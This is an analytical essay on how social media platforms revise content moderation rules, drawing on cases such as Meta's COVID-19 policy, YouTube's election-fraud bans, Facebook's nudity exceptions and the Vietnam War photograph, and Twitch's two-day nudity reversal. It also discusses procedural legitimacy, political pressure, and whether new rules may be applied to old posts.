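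The WHO ended the emergency on May 5, 2023, about two weeks later. On June 16, in an update to Clegg (2022), *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, Meta announced that its COVID-19 rules would no longer apply globally because "the global public health emergency declaration that triggered those rules has been lifted". It also declined to review the 80 claims one by one. Meta's formal reply, *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2023), explained that the Board had recommended this review on the premise that the emergency was continuing. Meta said its criteria for removal at scale were no longer met, so it would reassess its overall approach instead.

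The statement that nobody had died from COVID-19 was still false in July 2023, but moderators in most of the world now had to leave it up because E no longer held, though F still did. Meta had not changed its mind since April about whether these claims were true.

The old rule left part of this result to Meta's discretion. Meta's criteria for an emergency included a WHO declaration, but also a WHO designation of a disease as "communicable, deadly, or high risk", and COVID-19 was plainly still communicable. Meta treated the declaration as decisive, which was reasonable but not the only possible reading. In countries that still had an emergency of their own, Meta also stopped searching for false claims at scale and would remove them only after somebody brought them to its attention. The end of the WHO's emergency can't explain that change, since the three conditions could still hold in those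 countries. Meta had argued since 2022 that it could not apply different rules in different countries at scale, and the new arrangement was a compromise with that limit.

### Two changes of rule: YouTube and Twitter

YouTube banned false claims about the 2020 US presidential election after a finding changed. It already removed videos alleging that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome of a past presidential election, but it allowed such claims about the current one while officials were still counting. By December 8, 2020, a legal deadline for states to settle disputes over their results, enough states had certified them to determine the winner. YouTube's *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) announced the next day that moderators would treat 2020 like earlier elections. The change applied only to new uploads, so a video uploaded on December 7 that blamed the result on software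 glitches could stay up, but the same video uploaded on December 9 could not. YouTube also waited for official results before it banned fraud claims about the 2021 German and 2022 Brazilian elections.

On June 2, 2023, after tens of thousands of removals, YouTube ended its ban on claims that widespread fraud, errors or glitches had occurred in 2020 or other past US presidential elections. YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) still calls the claims false. The company's reason for ending the ban was that removals might restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". A moderator applying the old rule with all the facts known in June 2023 would still have removed the videos, so YouTube must have changed the rule itself.

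YouTube argued that removing the videos achieved little and had a drawback, which is a judgment about whether the rule was worth having. One could object that YouTube had made a new finding about harm. Its election policy, at least in its present form, belongs to a wider ban on misleading content with a "serious risk of egregious harm", and if the risk had passed, that ban would no longer have required removal. But YouTube did not argue that the videos had become harmless.

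YouTube has since dropped the remaining bans of this type. From January 31, 2025, its ban on false fraud claims covered only the Brazilian presidential elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022. Duong (2025), in *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections*, recorded the deletion of that ban on August 28, a little over a year before Brazil's next presidential election. As of March 2026, YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* still prohibited misleading people about how to vote, false claims that a candidate is ineligible, and calls to interfere with voting, but did not mention fraud in past elections. The 2023 entries in YouTube's public log of policy updates omit the US change. Anyone who relied on the log might date the end of the US ban to January 2025 and count a year and a half of correct verdicts as mistakes.

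Twitter, now X, dropped its COVID-19 rule without citing any finding. It announced in a short notice on its website that it had stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 information as of November 23, 2022. Elon Musk had bought the company less than a month earlier and was starting to reinstate banned accounts. Under the policy, moderators had removed some false claims and labeled others. Although Twitter described the change as an end to enforcement, it affected moderators' verdicts as well as their effort, since they no longer had a COVID-19 rule to apply to such claims.

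The WHO's emergency would last more than five more months, and health authorities had not withdrawn their findings on vaccines or masks. Meta had the same facts and continued to remove its 80 claims through the winter. By the summer of 2023, Twitter and Meta both allowed many of the same falsehoods, but Meta could point to a condition in its own policy that no longer held.

### When an authority changes its finding without new evidence

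Some rules refer to an authority's current guidance. As of July 2026, YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* prohibited content that poses a serious risk of egregious harm by contradicting local health authorities' guidance on specific conditions and substances, and stated that the policy may change when the guidance does. By then YouTube had retired its separate COVID-19 rules, citing "the reduced burden of disease", but its general vaccine rules still prohibited claims that vaccines make people magnetic.

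The rule also specifies which health authorities count, and YouTube has changed that too. In December 2024, its *Medical misinformation policy* covered content that contradicted local health authorities or the WHO. The 2026 version mentions only local health authorities. If a national authority disagrees with the WHO, a claim that agrees with the national authority would have violated the earlier policy but may be acceptable under the later one, even if neither body has changed its view.

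The United States came close to such a break on November 19, 2025, when the CDC, under a health secretary who had long campaigned against vaccines, rewrote its page on autism. The new page called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". This changed the official finding without any change in the state of the science. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* objected that numerous rigorous studies had failed to find any link, and The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reported distrust of the agency among researchers.

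YouTube did not follow the CDC, and eight months later it still listed the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism as an example of banned content. Moderators can rely on that example, but an American moderator who had only the general rule would find the claim harder to judge, because it no longer clearly contradicts the CDC's guidance. YouTube notes that its policies may lag behind new guidance and may not cover all of it, so the example may reflect a decision to keep the older finding or only a delay.

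### A test for telling the two apart

To a front-line moderator a changed finding and a changed rule can look identical: an entry disappears from a list, and posts that had to come down may stay up. An auditor can separate them with one question:

Would the old rule, applied to today's facts, give the new verdict?

If it would, a changed finding is enough to explain the new verdict. If it would not, the company has changed the rule.

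| Claim and date of change | Old rule on the new facts | New verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus is man-made (Meta, May 2021) | Allow, if authorities no longer judged the claim false or it never met the harm condition | Allow | The finding, or a correction of an earlier mistake |
| Nobody has died from COVID-19 (Meta, June 2023, in a country without an emergency) | Allow | Allow | The finding that an emergency existed |
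| Glitches decided the 2020 US election (YouTube, December 2020) | Remove | Remove | The finding, once states had certified the result |
| The same claim (YouTube, June 2023) | Remove | Allow | The rule |
| False COVID-19 claims (Twitter, November 2022) | Remove or label | No action under the COVID-19 policy | The rule |

The auditor has to apply the old general rule without the old list. Someone who used February's list to judge the man-made claim in June 2021 would answer "remove" every time, because the list contains the old finding, and would wrongly conclude that Meta had changed its rule. The auditor also needs dated records of the rule and the facts. When a company cites several reasons at once, it helps to check each condition separately, as with E, F and H.

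A change in the findings a rule relies on still needs its own reason. If YouTube deleted the MMR example and cited the CDC's new page, the new verdict might well follow from the old rule, but the auditor would have to ask why the CDC had rewritten the page.

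## Nudity: adding exceptions and redrawing categories

Platforms often change their nudity rules by keeping the ban and adding an exception for a class of images, such as photographs of breastfeeding. A moderator then removes an image only if it shows something the ban covers and no exception applies. A new exception can therefore change a verdict only from "remove" to "allow", and only for images in the exempted class.

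### How Facebook's exceptions grew

The earliest text in the change log of Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy banned uncovered female nipples, with exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, protest and health. The health exception included breast cancer awareness, gender confirmation surgery and images taken after a mastectomy. Visible genitals were banned outright until the next version, which allowed them in images of childbirth and in health-related situations, such as self-examination for cancer. A photograph of a birth showing genitals may therefore have been banned under the first version and allowed under the second. But moderators may already have been allowing such photographs, since Meta said that some later edits "reflect how we enforce this policy".

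Meta has also redrawn the categories. The early versions banned images of "real nude adults", which, read literally, did not cover computer-generated nudes. The ban now covers digital imagery, including AI-generated images, whether or not it looks like a real person. Paintings and sculptures belong to a separate category called real-world art. This kind of revision can change a verdict from "allow" to "remove", which a new exception cannot do.

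Other edits broadened a rule in one respect and narrowed it in another. A ban on squeezing a naked female breast became a ban on squeezing any female breast, but only with a grabbing motion that leaves marks and clearly changes the breast's shape.

As of October 25, 2026, Meta's rule for images of adults has several possible outcomes:

| Image | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Photograph or digital image of visible female nipples or genitals, with no exception | Remove |
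| Visible female nipples in a breastfeeding or protest context | Allow |
| Visible female nipples or genitals in a health context, such as cancer self-examination | Allow with a warning label |
| The same in the context of gender confirmation surgery | Adults only, with a label |
| The same in the context of famine, genocide or war crimes | Adults only, with a label |
| Painting or sculpture that focuses on nudity | Adults only, with a label |

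An auditor who recorded only "remove" and "allow" would miss some revisions to this rule. For example, an earlier version allowed photographs of mastectomy scars, while the current one adds that Meta sometimes puts a warning screen or an age limit on them.

### The breast cancer post

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted an image to Instagram, which Facebook owned, to raise awareness of breast cancer. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. An automated system trained to identify nudity removed the post. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the system had failed to recognize the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image.

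In December, after the Board had selected the case, Facebook restored the post, said the removal had been an error and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed and overturned the removal on January 28, 2021, finding that the exception for breast cancer awareness clearly covered the post. The verdict changed because the first one was wrong, since the policy, the image and the known facts had all stayed the same.

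The user could not easily have known this, because the removal notice cited Instagram's own guidelines, which allowed photos of mastectomy scars and active breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. The Board recommended that Facebook add this exception, and by January 2023 Instagram's guidelines included it. The addition should not have changed any verdicts, because Facebook's fuller standards already applied to Instagram.

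Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that the company took no further action on the post because it had already restored it in 2020. Meta declined the Oversight Board's recommendation to let users appeal to a human when an automated system removes their post for nudity. Correcting the 2020 verdict did not prevent the same kind of error from happening again. In a later case about breast cancer images, the Board overturned another removal and repeated its advice.

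### Two posts about top surgery

On January 17, 2023, the Oversight Board overturned the removal of two Instagram posts from an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes pictures of bare chests with the nipples covered, by tape in one post and by hands in the other. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations towards one partner's top surgery, an operation to create a flatter chest.

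Moderators had disagreed about both posts. Human reviewers left the first post up after three users reported it, but another reviewer removed it after a fourth report. Reviewers twice found the second post acceptable before another reviewer removed it. When the couple appealed, human reviewers looked at both posts again and did not restore them. The Board took these differences as a sign that the rules were unclear to moderators and did not attribute them to a policy revision.

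The reviewers who removed the posts applied the rule against sexual solicitation. Meta's internal guidance was so broad that a link to a fundraiser could count as an implicit offer, and it listed covered female breasts as a suggestive pose. A moderator who applied both points mechanically could conclude that the couple were offering sex. Meta acknowledged that some moderators make such removals through an "overly-technical application" of its guidance. It called both removals errors and restored the posts after the Board took the cases. This was also a correction, but less clearly so than in the breast cancer case, because the guidance gave the moderators some grounds for removal.

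The Board also criticized the nudity rule, which had at least 18 additional internal factors about nipples and the exceptions for them. Under one of these, moderators had to allow nipples in an explicitly non-binary context. The Board pointed out that the same image would be prohibited if a cisgender woman (one whose gender matches the sex recorded at her birth) posted it, but permitted if someone who identified as non-binary did. In the formula, x is the same and c differs, so both verdicts are correct, but an auditor who matched posts by image alone would think they contradict each other.

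Each exception also needs its own definitions. For mastectomies, "scarring" included the area where the breast tissue used to be, even if no surgical scar was visible. The Board noted that the list of exceptions had grown substantially and would probably keep growing. An exception may thus make the policy fairer to the people it covers while giving moderators another boundary to disagree about.

The Board recommended replacing all this with criteria that treat people the same regardless of sex or gender. Meta's current rule still bans visible "female nipples" and relies on exceptions.

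### The photograph from the Vietnam War

*The Terror of War*, taken in 1972, shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked down a road after a napalm attack burned her. In 2016 a Facebook moderator removed the photograph from an account in Norway. The newspaper Aftenposten posted it in protest, and Facebook removed it again. The Norwegian prime minister, Erna Solberg, then posted it, and Facebook removed that copy too. The company first defended its decision, saying it was hard to allow a photograph of a nude child in one instance and not in others. It reversed the decision the next day, September 9.

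Justin Osofsky, who ran Facebook's community operations, called the removal a "mistake". But two former employees told Reuters that trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove (Toh, 2016, *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies*). The trainers explained that it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent, and that its historical significance made no difference. If their account is accurate, the moderator had applied the policy correctly.

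*Facebook Agrees to Reinstate Vietnam Photo After Censorship Backlash* (Ingram, 2016) reproduces in full Facebook's statement of September 9, which also acknowledged that an image of a naked child would normally be presumed to violate the company's standards. Senior executives overrode the rule for this one photograph, which the company restored because it was "an iconic image of historical importance".

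Facebook announced a general exception six weeks later, on October 21 (Fortune, 2016). In *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) wrote that "in the weeks ahead" Facebook would begin to allow more items that people find newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if they might otherwise violate its standards. The company had not yet worked out how to do this. In September 2019, Facebook put the newsworthiness exception into the preamble to its rules (*Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards*, 2019).

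Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* now attributes the photograph's presence on its platforms to this exception. The company had restored the photograph before the exception existed, so a reader relying on that account might misdate the change or mistake the override for an application of a general rule.

| Type of change | Was the first verdict right under the policy in force? | Which other verdicts should change |
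|---|---|---|
| Correction (breast cancer post, 2020) | No | All removals of similar posts, which were errors from the start |
| Override (war photograph, September 2016) | Yes | Only those on copies of the same photograph |
| General exception (newsworthiness, October 2016) | Yes | Those on all images in the exempted class, once the exception takes effect |

### When other moderators should follow

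Suppose a moderator in the autumn of 2016 came across a different photograph of a naked child fleeing a bombing. Before September 9, the correct verdict was "remove". It was still "remove" on September 10, even if the moderator thought the two photographs equally important, because Facebook had promised to permit only the one image. Osofsky wrote that there is often no clear line between nude images that are historically significant and those that are not. Moderators who each drew that line for themselves would soon have disagreed.

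The October announcement did not settle the matter either, because it indicated the direction of the policy but gave moderators no test to apply and no exact starting date. Until they had these details, moderators could only remove the photograph or pass it to someone with more authority. Twitch (2020), the live-streaming platform, made this principle explicit when it updated its rules on nudity and attire in April 2020. Streamers could propose new exceptions by email, but had to follow the standard rules "in the meantime".

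Facebook warned that it would have to adjust its review systems to allow copies of the photograph of Kim Phuc, and that people should be able to share the image "in the coming days". If a moderator who hadn't been told of the executives' decision had removed a copy on September 10, the removal would have conflicted with that decision, but it would not have been evidence of bad judgment.

Front-line moderators still don't decide what is newsworthy. According to Meta, reviewers consider several factors before they escalate a post to the content policy team. A moderator who sees a newsworthy nude image should therefore escalate it, and one who allows it without escalating it has departed from the procedure, even if the policy team would have agreed.

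The team can grant a "narrow" allowance for a single piece of content or a "scaled" one that applies more broadly, for instance to a phrase. Meta documented 69 allowances in the year to June 2023, 17 of them scaled, and 44 in the year to June 2025, 6 of them scaled. Most were therefore narrow overrides made under a general power. In one case, Meta allowed a Brazilian politician's post with a film clip showing uncovered nipples, because the post criticized the government's funding of cinema. Someone who posted the same clip without the political argument could not have relied on that allowance. A scaled allowance is closer to an exception, and should change other moderators' verdicts once they learn of it.

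Meta's current exception for nudity in the context of war crimes covers a whole class of images of adults, and Meta does not list it among the rules that require additional information or context to enforce. Moderators can presumably apply it without waiting for executives to rule on each photograph.

### Two days of drawn nudity on Twitch

On December 13, 2023, Twitch began to allow nudity in drawings, animation and sculpture under a new sexual content policy, announced in a post that Dataconomy (2023) reproduces. Streamers could show fictional breasts, buttocks and genitals if they labeled the stream as containing sexual themes, but fictional sex acts remained prohibited. According to Quartz, Twitch acknowledged that its previous policy had "disproportionately penalized" women.

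Dan Clancy, Twitch's chief executive, withdrew the permission on December 15. PetaPixel's *Twitch Allowed Nudity Then Immediately Changed Its Mind, Citing AI* (2023) includes the company's post from that day. Some streamers had broken the new rules, but Clancy acknowledged that the rules allowed much of the content that worried people. He said that Twitch "went too far" and that AI can produce realistic images that are hard to distinguish from photographs. The second reason concerned the category itself, because moderators can't treat drawings and photographs differently if they can't tell them apart. Twitch then banned real and fictional nudity in any medium, except in games with a Mature rating.

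The reversal took effect the same day, as Kotaku reported, but it did not undo the whole December revision. Kotaku Australia noted that Twitch kept its changes on body painting, exotic dancing and streams that focus on certain clothed parts of the body. The correct verdicts on three kinds of labeled stream were therefore:

| Content | December 12 | December 14 | December 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a nude figure | Remove | Allow | Remove |
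| Deliberate focus on clothed breasts | Remove | Allow | Allow |
| Drawn sex act | Remove | Remove | Remove |

Suppose a moderator judged 100 labeled drawings of nude figures on each of these days and followed the policy every time. All 300 verdicts would be correct. An auditor who had the verdicts without their dates would see 200 removals and 100 permissions for the same kind of drawing, and might attribute the difference to noise. If the auditor scored all the verdicts by the December 16 policy, the moderator's accuracy would be 67 percent. To score the December 15 verdicts correctly, the auditor would need to know the hour as well as the day.

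The permission was a policy revision even though it lasted only two days. Its haste is relevant to whether Twitch revised the policy properly, but doesn't change which rule moderators had to apply on December 14.

Auditors also need dates to find stale verdicts. An auditor who compared only December 12 with December 16 would find the same verdict on drawn nudity and could miss both changes. A moderator unaware of the permission would have removed all 300 drawings and looked consistent, although the 100 removals on December 14 were stale.

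## What makes a deliberate revision legitimate

Moderators at Twitch had to allow drawn nudity on December 14, 2023, even though the company's chief executive conceded a day later that the rule went too far. A rule can bind moderators while the way the company adopted it remains open to criticism. One argument would make such criticism pointless:

1. The company changed the rule deliberately.
2. Those in charge of the rules made the change.
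3. Therefore the change was legitimate.

The first premise is usually easy to check, but a company can deliberately edit a policy without intending the verdicts that result. For example, Meta's 2022 rewording of its ban on Holocaust denial could have led a moderator to allow posts that Meta still wanted removed.

In the second premise, "in charge" can mean able to change the rules or entitled to change them. It has to mean entitled, because a trainer who rewrites a slide can alter the verdicts of a whole office without any right to do so. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and company law entitles him to have its policies rewritten.

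A revision can be deliberate, and made by people entitled to make it, without being legitimate. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave an example in *The Morality of Law* (1964). A king named Rex inherits the throne and sets out to reform the law. He decides cases one at a time without general rules, then writes a code and keeps it secret. Later versions are retroactive, unintelligible or contradictory, demand the impossible, or change too often for anybody to follow. His last code is a good one, but he ignores it in his own judgments. Fuller concluded that Rex had failed to make any law, though he had acted deliberately and nobody had disputed his right to the throne.

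### Seven conditions

Fuller drew eight requirements from the story. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should apply them as announced. He was writing about states, but two later documents apply similar ideas to companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law, though Meta has publicly committed to them. Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is binding law for platforms that operate in the EU, and governs their terms and conditions. Together with Fuller, they suggest seven conditions for a policy revision:

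1. **Authority.** The people who adopted the revision were entitled to do so.
2. **Publication.** Users can read the new rule by the time it applies to them. Article 14 requires platforms to tell users about significant changes, and the largest platforms must publish their terms in the official languages of every EU country they serve.
3. **Stated reasons.** The company explains why it changed the rule. Neither Fuller's list nor Article 14 requires this. The Oversight Board takes it from a UN expert's 2019 report, under which companies should explain in advance why their rules differ from international human rights standards.
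4. **Regular procedure.** The company follows its usual steps and examines who might be harmed. Guiding Principle 18 calls for consultation with affected groups, and the official commentary lists a policy change among the occasions for an assessment beforehand.
5. **Clarity.** Users can tell what the rule forbids, and moderators can apply it without guessing. Article 14 asks for "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language".
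6. **No punishment for past conduct.** The company doesn't penalize people for posts that its rules allowed at the time.
7. **A way to contest.** People can object to the rule and get an answer. The Guiding Principles ask companies to provide a channel for grievances, and the DSA gives users a right to complain about individual decisions, but a complaint about a verdict doesn't usually reach the rule behind it.

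A revision can meet these conditions to varying degrees. Fuller thought that completely failing any one of his requirements was fatal, but that lawmakers often had to compromise between them. Haste, for example, is easier to defend when each day of delay does damage, as Twitch could argue about its two-day reversal.

A private company is bound by its promises and by laws such as the DSA, even if it otherwise owes its users no procedure. Meta's commitment to the Guiding Principles is a promise about how it makes decisions as well as what it decides. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that Meta should be free to moderate speech on its platform "as it sees fit" (Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*). That is a good argument against letting governments write the rules, but it does not release Meta from these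 obligations.

### Procedure and content

A company can meet all seven conditions and still adopt a bad rule. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this objection to Fuller's requirements in 1965. He argued that they were principles of effective lawmaking and compatible with very great injustice, much as a poisoner can have sound principles for choosing a poison.

Two of Meta's revisions illustrate the difference between judging the procedure and judging the rule. Meta consulted widely on the word "Zionist" in 2024, but 7amleh and other groups still objected to the rule itself. In January 2025 Meta followed a much weaker procedure, yet Inserra praised the company for loosening policies that restrict "important social speech".

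The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also judged Meta's new rules separately from the company's motives. EFF generally supports moves towards freer expression on platforms "regardless of their political motivation", and it was encouraged that Meta had acknowledged the mistakes of automated moderation. But two days after the announcement, it warned that the rewritten hate speech rules would harm vulnerable users.

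In *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* (2025), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy advisor at New York University, condemns the content of Meta's revision on human rights grounds. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that international law allows limits on speech to protect other people's rights and requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination. On this view, Meta broke its commitment by putting free speech ahead of protection from hatred, and more consultation would not have fixed that. The effects are also disputed, and Meta has rejected claims that the revision led to more antisemitic posts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

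The separation is not perfect, because the Guiding Principles ask companies to avoid harming people's rights. A revision that plainly harmed those rights would violate the Principles however carefully the company had prepared it. In the Oversight Board's decision on two videos about transgender people, a minority of the Board thought the January changes failed for this reason. The Board as a whole asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy so that the rules would be framed neutrally. Meta replied that a clear explanation may sometimes have to include language some people find offensive.

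It is better for an auditor to record objections to a rule's content separately from judgments about its legitimacy. People will always disagree about what counts as hate speech. If disagreement alone made a rule illegitimate, almost every revision would fail, and the auditor could no longer distinguish a properly adopted rule from one that somebody had added covertly.

### The dispute over January 2025

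Meta's best evidence for its January 2025 revision was its own error rate. In the announcement, Joel Kaplan wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes, made against content that hadn't violated any rule.

Such errors are a reason to improve enforcement, and according to its human rights report for 2025, Meta tuned its automated systems to require much more confidence before removing a post (Meta (2026)). Meta needed a separate reason to loosen its rules, and it published Kaplan's comparison with Congress and television on the day of the change. Whether that comparison is a good reason is a question of content.

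In April 2025 the Oversight Board published its first decisions to take account of the revision, covering 11 cases, and criticized the procedure Meta had followed. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* describes the changes as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and without public information about any earlier study of their effects on human rights. The Board did not find that Meta had made no such study, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell. According to the Board, significant changes usually go through Meta's Policy Product Forum, which includes engagement with the people affected.

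On June 20, 2025, Meta replied in an update to its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) that it had "assessed the risks of the changes" before January 7 and had considered what would reduce them, such as its other policies and user reports. The reply didn't include any findings, the date of the assessment or the names of people consulted. User reports are also a questionable safeguard, because Meta was planning to rely on them more heavily at the same time. The Oversight Board had already warned that this could increase the work of reviewing reports, and that users don't always find out when their reports go unreviewed.

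The Board made three parallel recommendations about the revision, concerning immigrants, LGBTQIA+ people and people in what it calls global majority regions. In each, it asked Meta to identify possible harms, address them, and report on progress every six months. Meta promised to assess whether this was feasible. A year later, on June 5, 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* still listed all three as "Assessing Feasibility". The list isn't always up to date, since it gave the same status to the Board's request that Meta add the Polish word "murzyn" to its slur list, which Meta had settled months before.

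Meta had announced its decision on "murzyn" in its report on the second half of 2025, which *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced on March 19. Meta decided to treat the word as a proxy for a protected group instead of a slur, so moderators would remove attacks that use it but not every derogatory use. Meta also began asking outside organizations in high-risk countries which words its slur lists should include. These steps improve later revisions of the lists but do not make up for the lack of consultation before January 7.

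Meta's human rights reports don't fill the gap either. The report for 2024 explicitly leaves out the January changes (Meta (2025)), which is reasonable for a report on the previous year. The next one, published in August 2026, presents the revision as a way to reduce the risk that Meta's own rules limit free expression, and says that in 2025 Meta discussed the impact of the changes with human rights groups, vulnerable communities, academics and regulators. Such discussions have some value because the Guiding Principles treat due diligence as a continuing task, but people consulted after a rule takes effect can't influence whether the company adopts it.

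Meta can choose to consult the Oversight Board before it changes a policy. In January 2025, it announced that it would replace fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. Before extending the system to other countries, Meta asked the Board what factors should lead it to exclude a country. The Board accepted the request in November 2025 and published its advice in March 2026.

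The January revision was more transparent than the earlier policy in one respect, because it published two exceptions that Meta was already making. Unpublished guidance had told reviewers to allow calls to exclude people from sports on the basis of gender, and Meta's policy teams had allowed similar calls about bathrooms. The Oversight Board generally welcomed the publication of these exceptions, though some of its members objected to the exceptions themselves. By contrast, Meta had enforced a December 2023 update worldwide for many months while publishing it only in US English. Users elsewhere saw an outdated translation until the Board asked about it.

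The revision was hard to contest. The Board received 658 public comments on the two videos about transgender people, but the comment period had closed before January 7, so none of them discussed the new rules. The Board can overturn a verdict, but its advice on policy is not binding. No outside body could have stopped or delayed the revision, and Meta has been free to leave the Board's three main requests unresolved.

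### The charge of political capture

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who studies content moderation, made a more serious accusation in The Intercept's article on the leaked training material. She called the revision "the open political capture of Facebook" and said the changes pandered to one party. If she is right, the revision fails on authority, because Meta's managers approved a decision that someone else had in effect made.

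The charge combines a claim about the rules with a claim about why Meta adopted them. The text of the rules partly supports the first claim, because it created exceptions on gender and sexual orientation and reduced protection for immigrants, all subjects on which American conservatives had complained of censorship. But Meta could have adopted rules that pleased conservatives without doing so in response to their demands.

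Some evidence also supports the second claim. A few weeks before the revision, Brendan Carr, Donald Trump's choice to head the Federal Communications Commission, accused Meta of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and wrote that the government might review its moderation (SiliconANGLE (2025)). On January 7, Trump was asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to his past threats and answered, "Probably." But Trump had an interest in taking credit and could not know what had motivated Zuckerberg.

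Zuckerberg (2025) gave a different account in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, presenting the revision as a return to views he had set out in a speech at Georgetown University five years earlier. He blamed governments and established media for pushing "to censor more and more", and he also openly cited the recent elections, as Ortutay reported. A company may properly take account of a shift in public opinion, but giving way to a regulator's threat is harder to justify. Either would have led to a revision at about the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show which occurred.

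The capture charge therefore remains unproven, but Meta made it harder to rebut by departing from its usual procedure. Months of research, drafts and consultation would have left dated evidence of other reasons for the revision.

### Pressure from governments

A few months earlier, Zuckerberg had complained about pressure from the other side. On August 26, 2024, he wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, that senior Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months in 2021 to remove some COVID-19 content, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not been more outspoken about it. But he also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", and that Meta took responsibility for changes it had made "in the wake of this pressure".

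In the letter, Meta's chief executive says that officials pressed the company and that some changes followed. He doesn't identify the changes or show that Meta would otherwise have decided differently. He also wrote the letter three years later, to a politician who was investigating the alleged censorship.

An internal exchange that Jordan's committee released in 2023 is more specific. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, asked colleagues why the company had been removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made. A vice president replied that they had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and shouldn't have done it. That pressure may explain why Facebook added the claim to its COVID-19 list without showing that it met the company's condition of physical harm. But the vice president also mentioned "others", and Biden had been president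 for only 19 days when Facebook started the removals.

Alphabet, which owns YouTube, sent Jordan a similar letter through its lawyers on September 23, 2025. Alphabet said Biden administration officials had conducted "repeated and sustained outreach" about COVID-19 content that did not violate YouTube's policies, but that the company continued to develop and enforce its policies independently. The letter is evidence that officials asked for more than the rules required, but not that YouTube complied. If Alphabet's account is accurate, YouTube made its own decisions about its COVID-19 rules.

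In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pushing platforms to suppress speech. On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and a likely future restriction of their posts. The majority noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgment. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that one of the users had standing and that the officials had probably violated the First Amendment.

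A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously restated that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not threaten it to make it suppress speech. An auditor can use the same distinction. If a health official shows a platform that a claim is endangering patients, the platform can publish that reason and others can check it. If the official threatens an investigation instead, the platform has a motive to revise its rule but no reason to think the new rule is better.

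Auditors should apply this test equally to both administrations. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that Meta should not compromise its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction". Someone who takes the 2021 messages as proof of capture but dismisses Carr's letter, or does the reverse, is probably judging the content of the rules.

### Old posts under new rules

A revision also affects posts and accounts that already exist. The Oversight Board dealt with this in its January 2024 *Holocaust Denial* decision. On September 8, 2020, an Instagram user posted a meme in which a cartoon character disputed the number of Holocaust victims. Facebook announced its ban on Holocaust denial 34 days later. A human reviewer wrongly left the meme up in May 2023, and Meta removed it only after the Board took the case.

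The Oversight Board did not consider the removal retroactive, although by Meta's account the rules had allowed the meme when the user posted it. The Board reasoned that people can keep seeing a post for as long as the platform hosts it, so a new rule applies to what the platform is showing now. It held that Meta must remove old posts after a substantive change to its most serious hate speech rules, or where lives are at risk.

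The Board held that Meta should not give strikes for content it permitted at the time of posting. A strike is a mark against an account, and enough of them can lead to restrictions. Unlike removing a post, which changes what people can see from then on, a strike punishes the user for a choice made under the old rule.

Meta's strike policy only partly follows this principle. For most violations, Meta doesn't count strikes on content posted more than 90 days earlier, and for more severe ones the limit is four years. The user in this case got no standard strike because the meme was too old. But if a moderator had removed it on October 20, 2020, when it was 42 days old, the user could have received a strike under the 90-day limit for a post made before the ban. The limit therefore doesn't protect users whose posts moderators find soon after a revision.

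Such a strike would not have been retroactive if the Board was right that the earlier text already covered the meme, because the user would then have broken a rule in September. An auditor therefore has to decide what the earlier text meant, even when the post's exact age is known.

YouTube applied its 2020 election rule only to new uploads. This protected users from surprise, but it meant that identical videos got different verdicts depending on when they were uploaded.

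### Accounts banned under withdrawn rules

When a platform loosens a rule, some people may already have lost their accounts for saying what the new rule allows. YouTube, for example, had terminated channels for repeated violations of COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in effect. In its September 2025 letter, Alphabet promised all of those channels' creators an opportunity to return.

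On October 9, YouTube opened a pilot program that let some creators apply for a new channel at least a year after losing their old one. It said it would consider how severe or persistent their violations had been. Those it accepted would start without their old subscribers but could re-upload old videos that followed the current rules. People banned for copyright infringement could not apply. In practice, the letter's promise meant a chance to apply for a new channel without getting the old one back.

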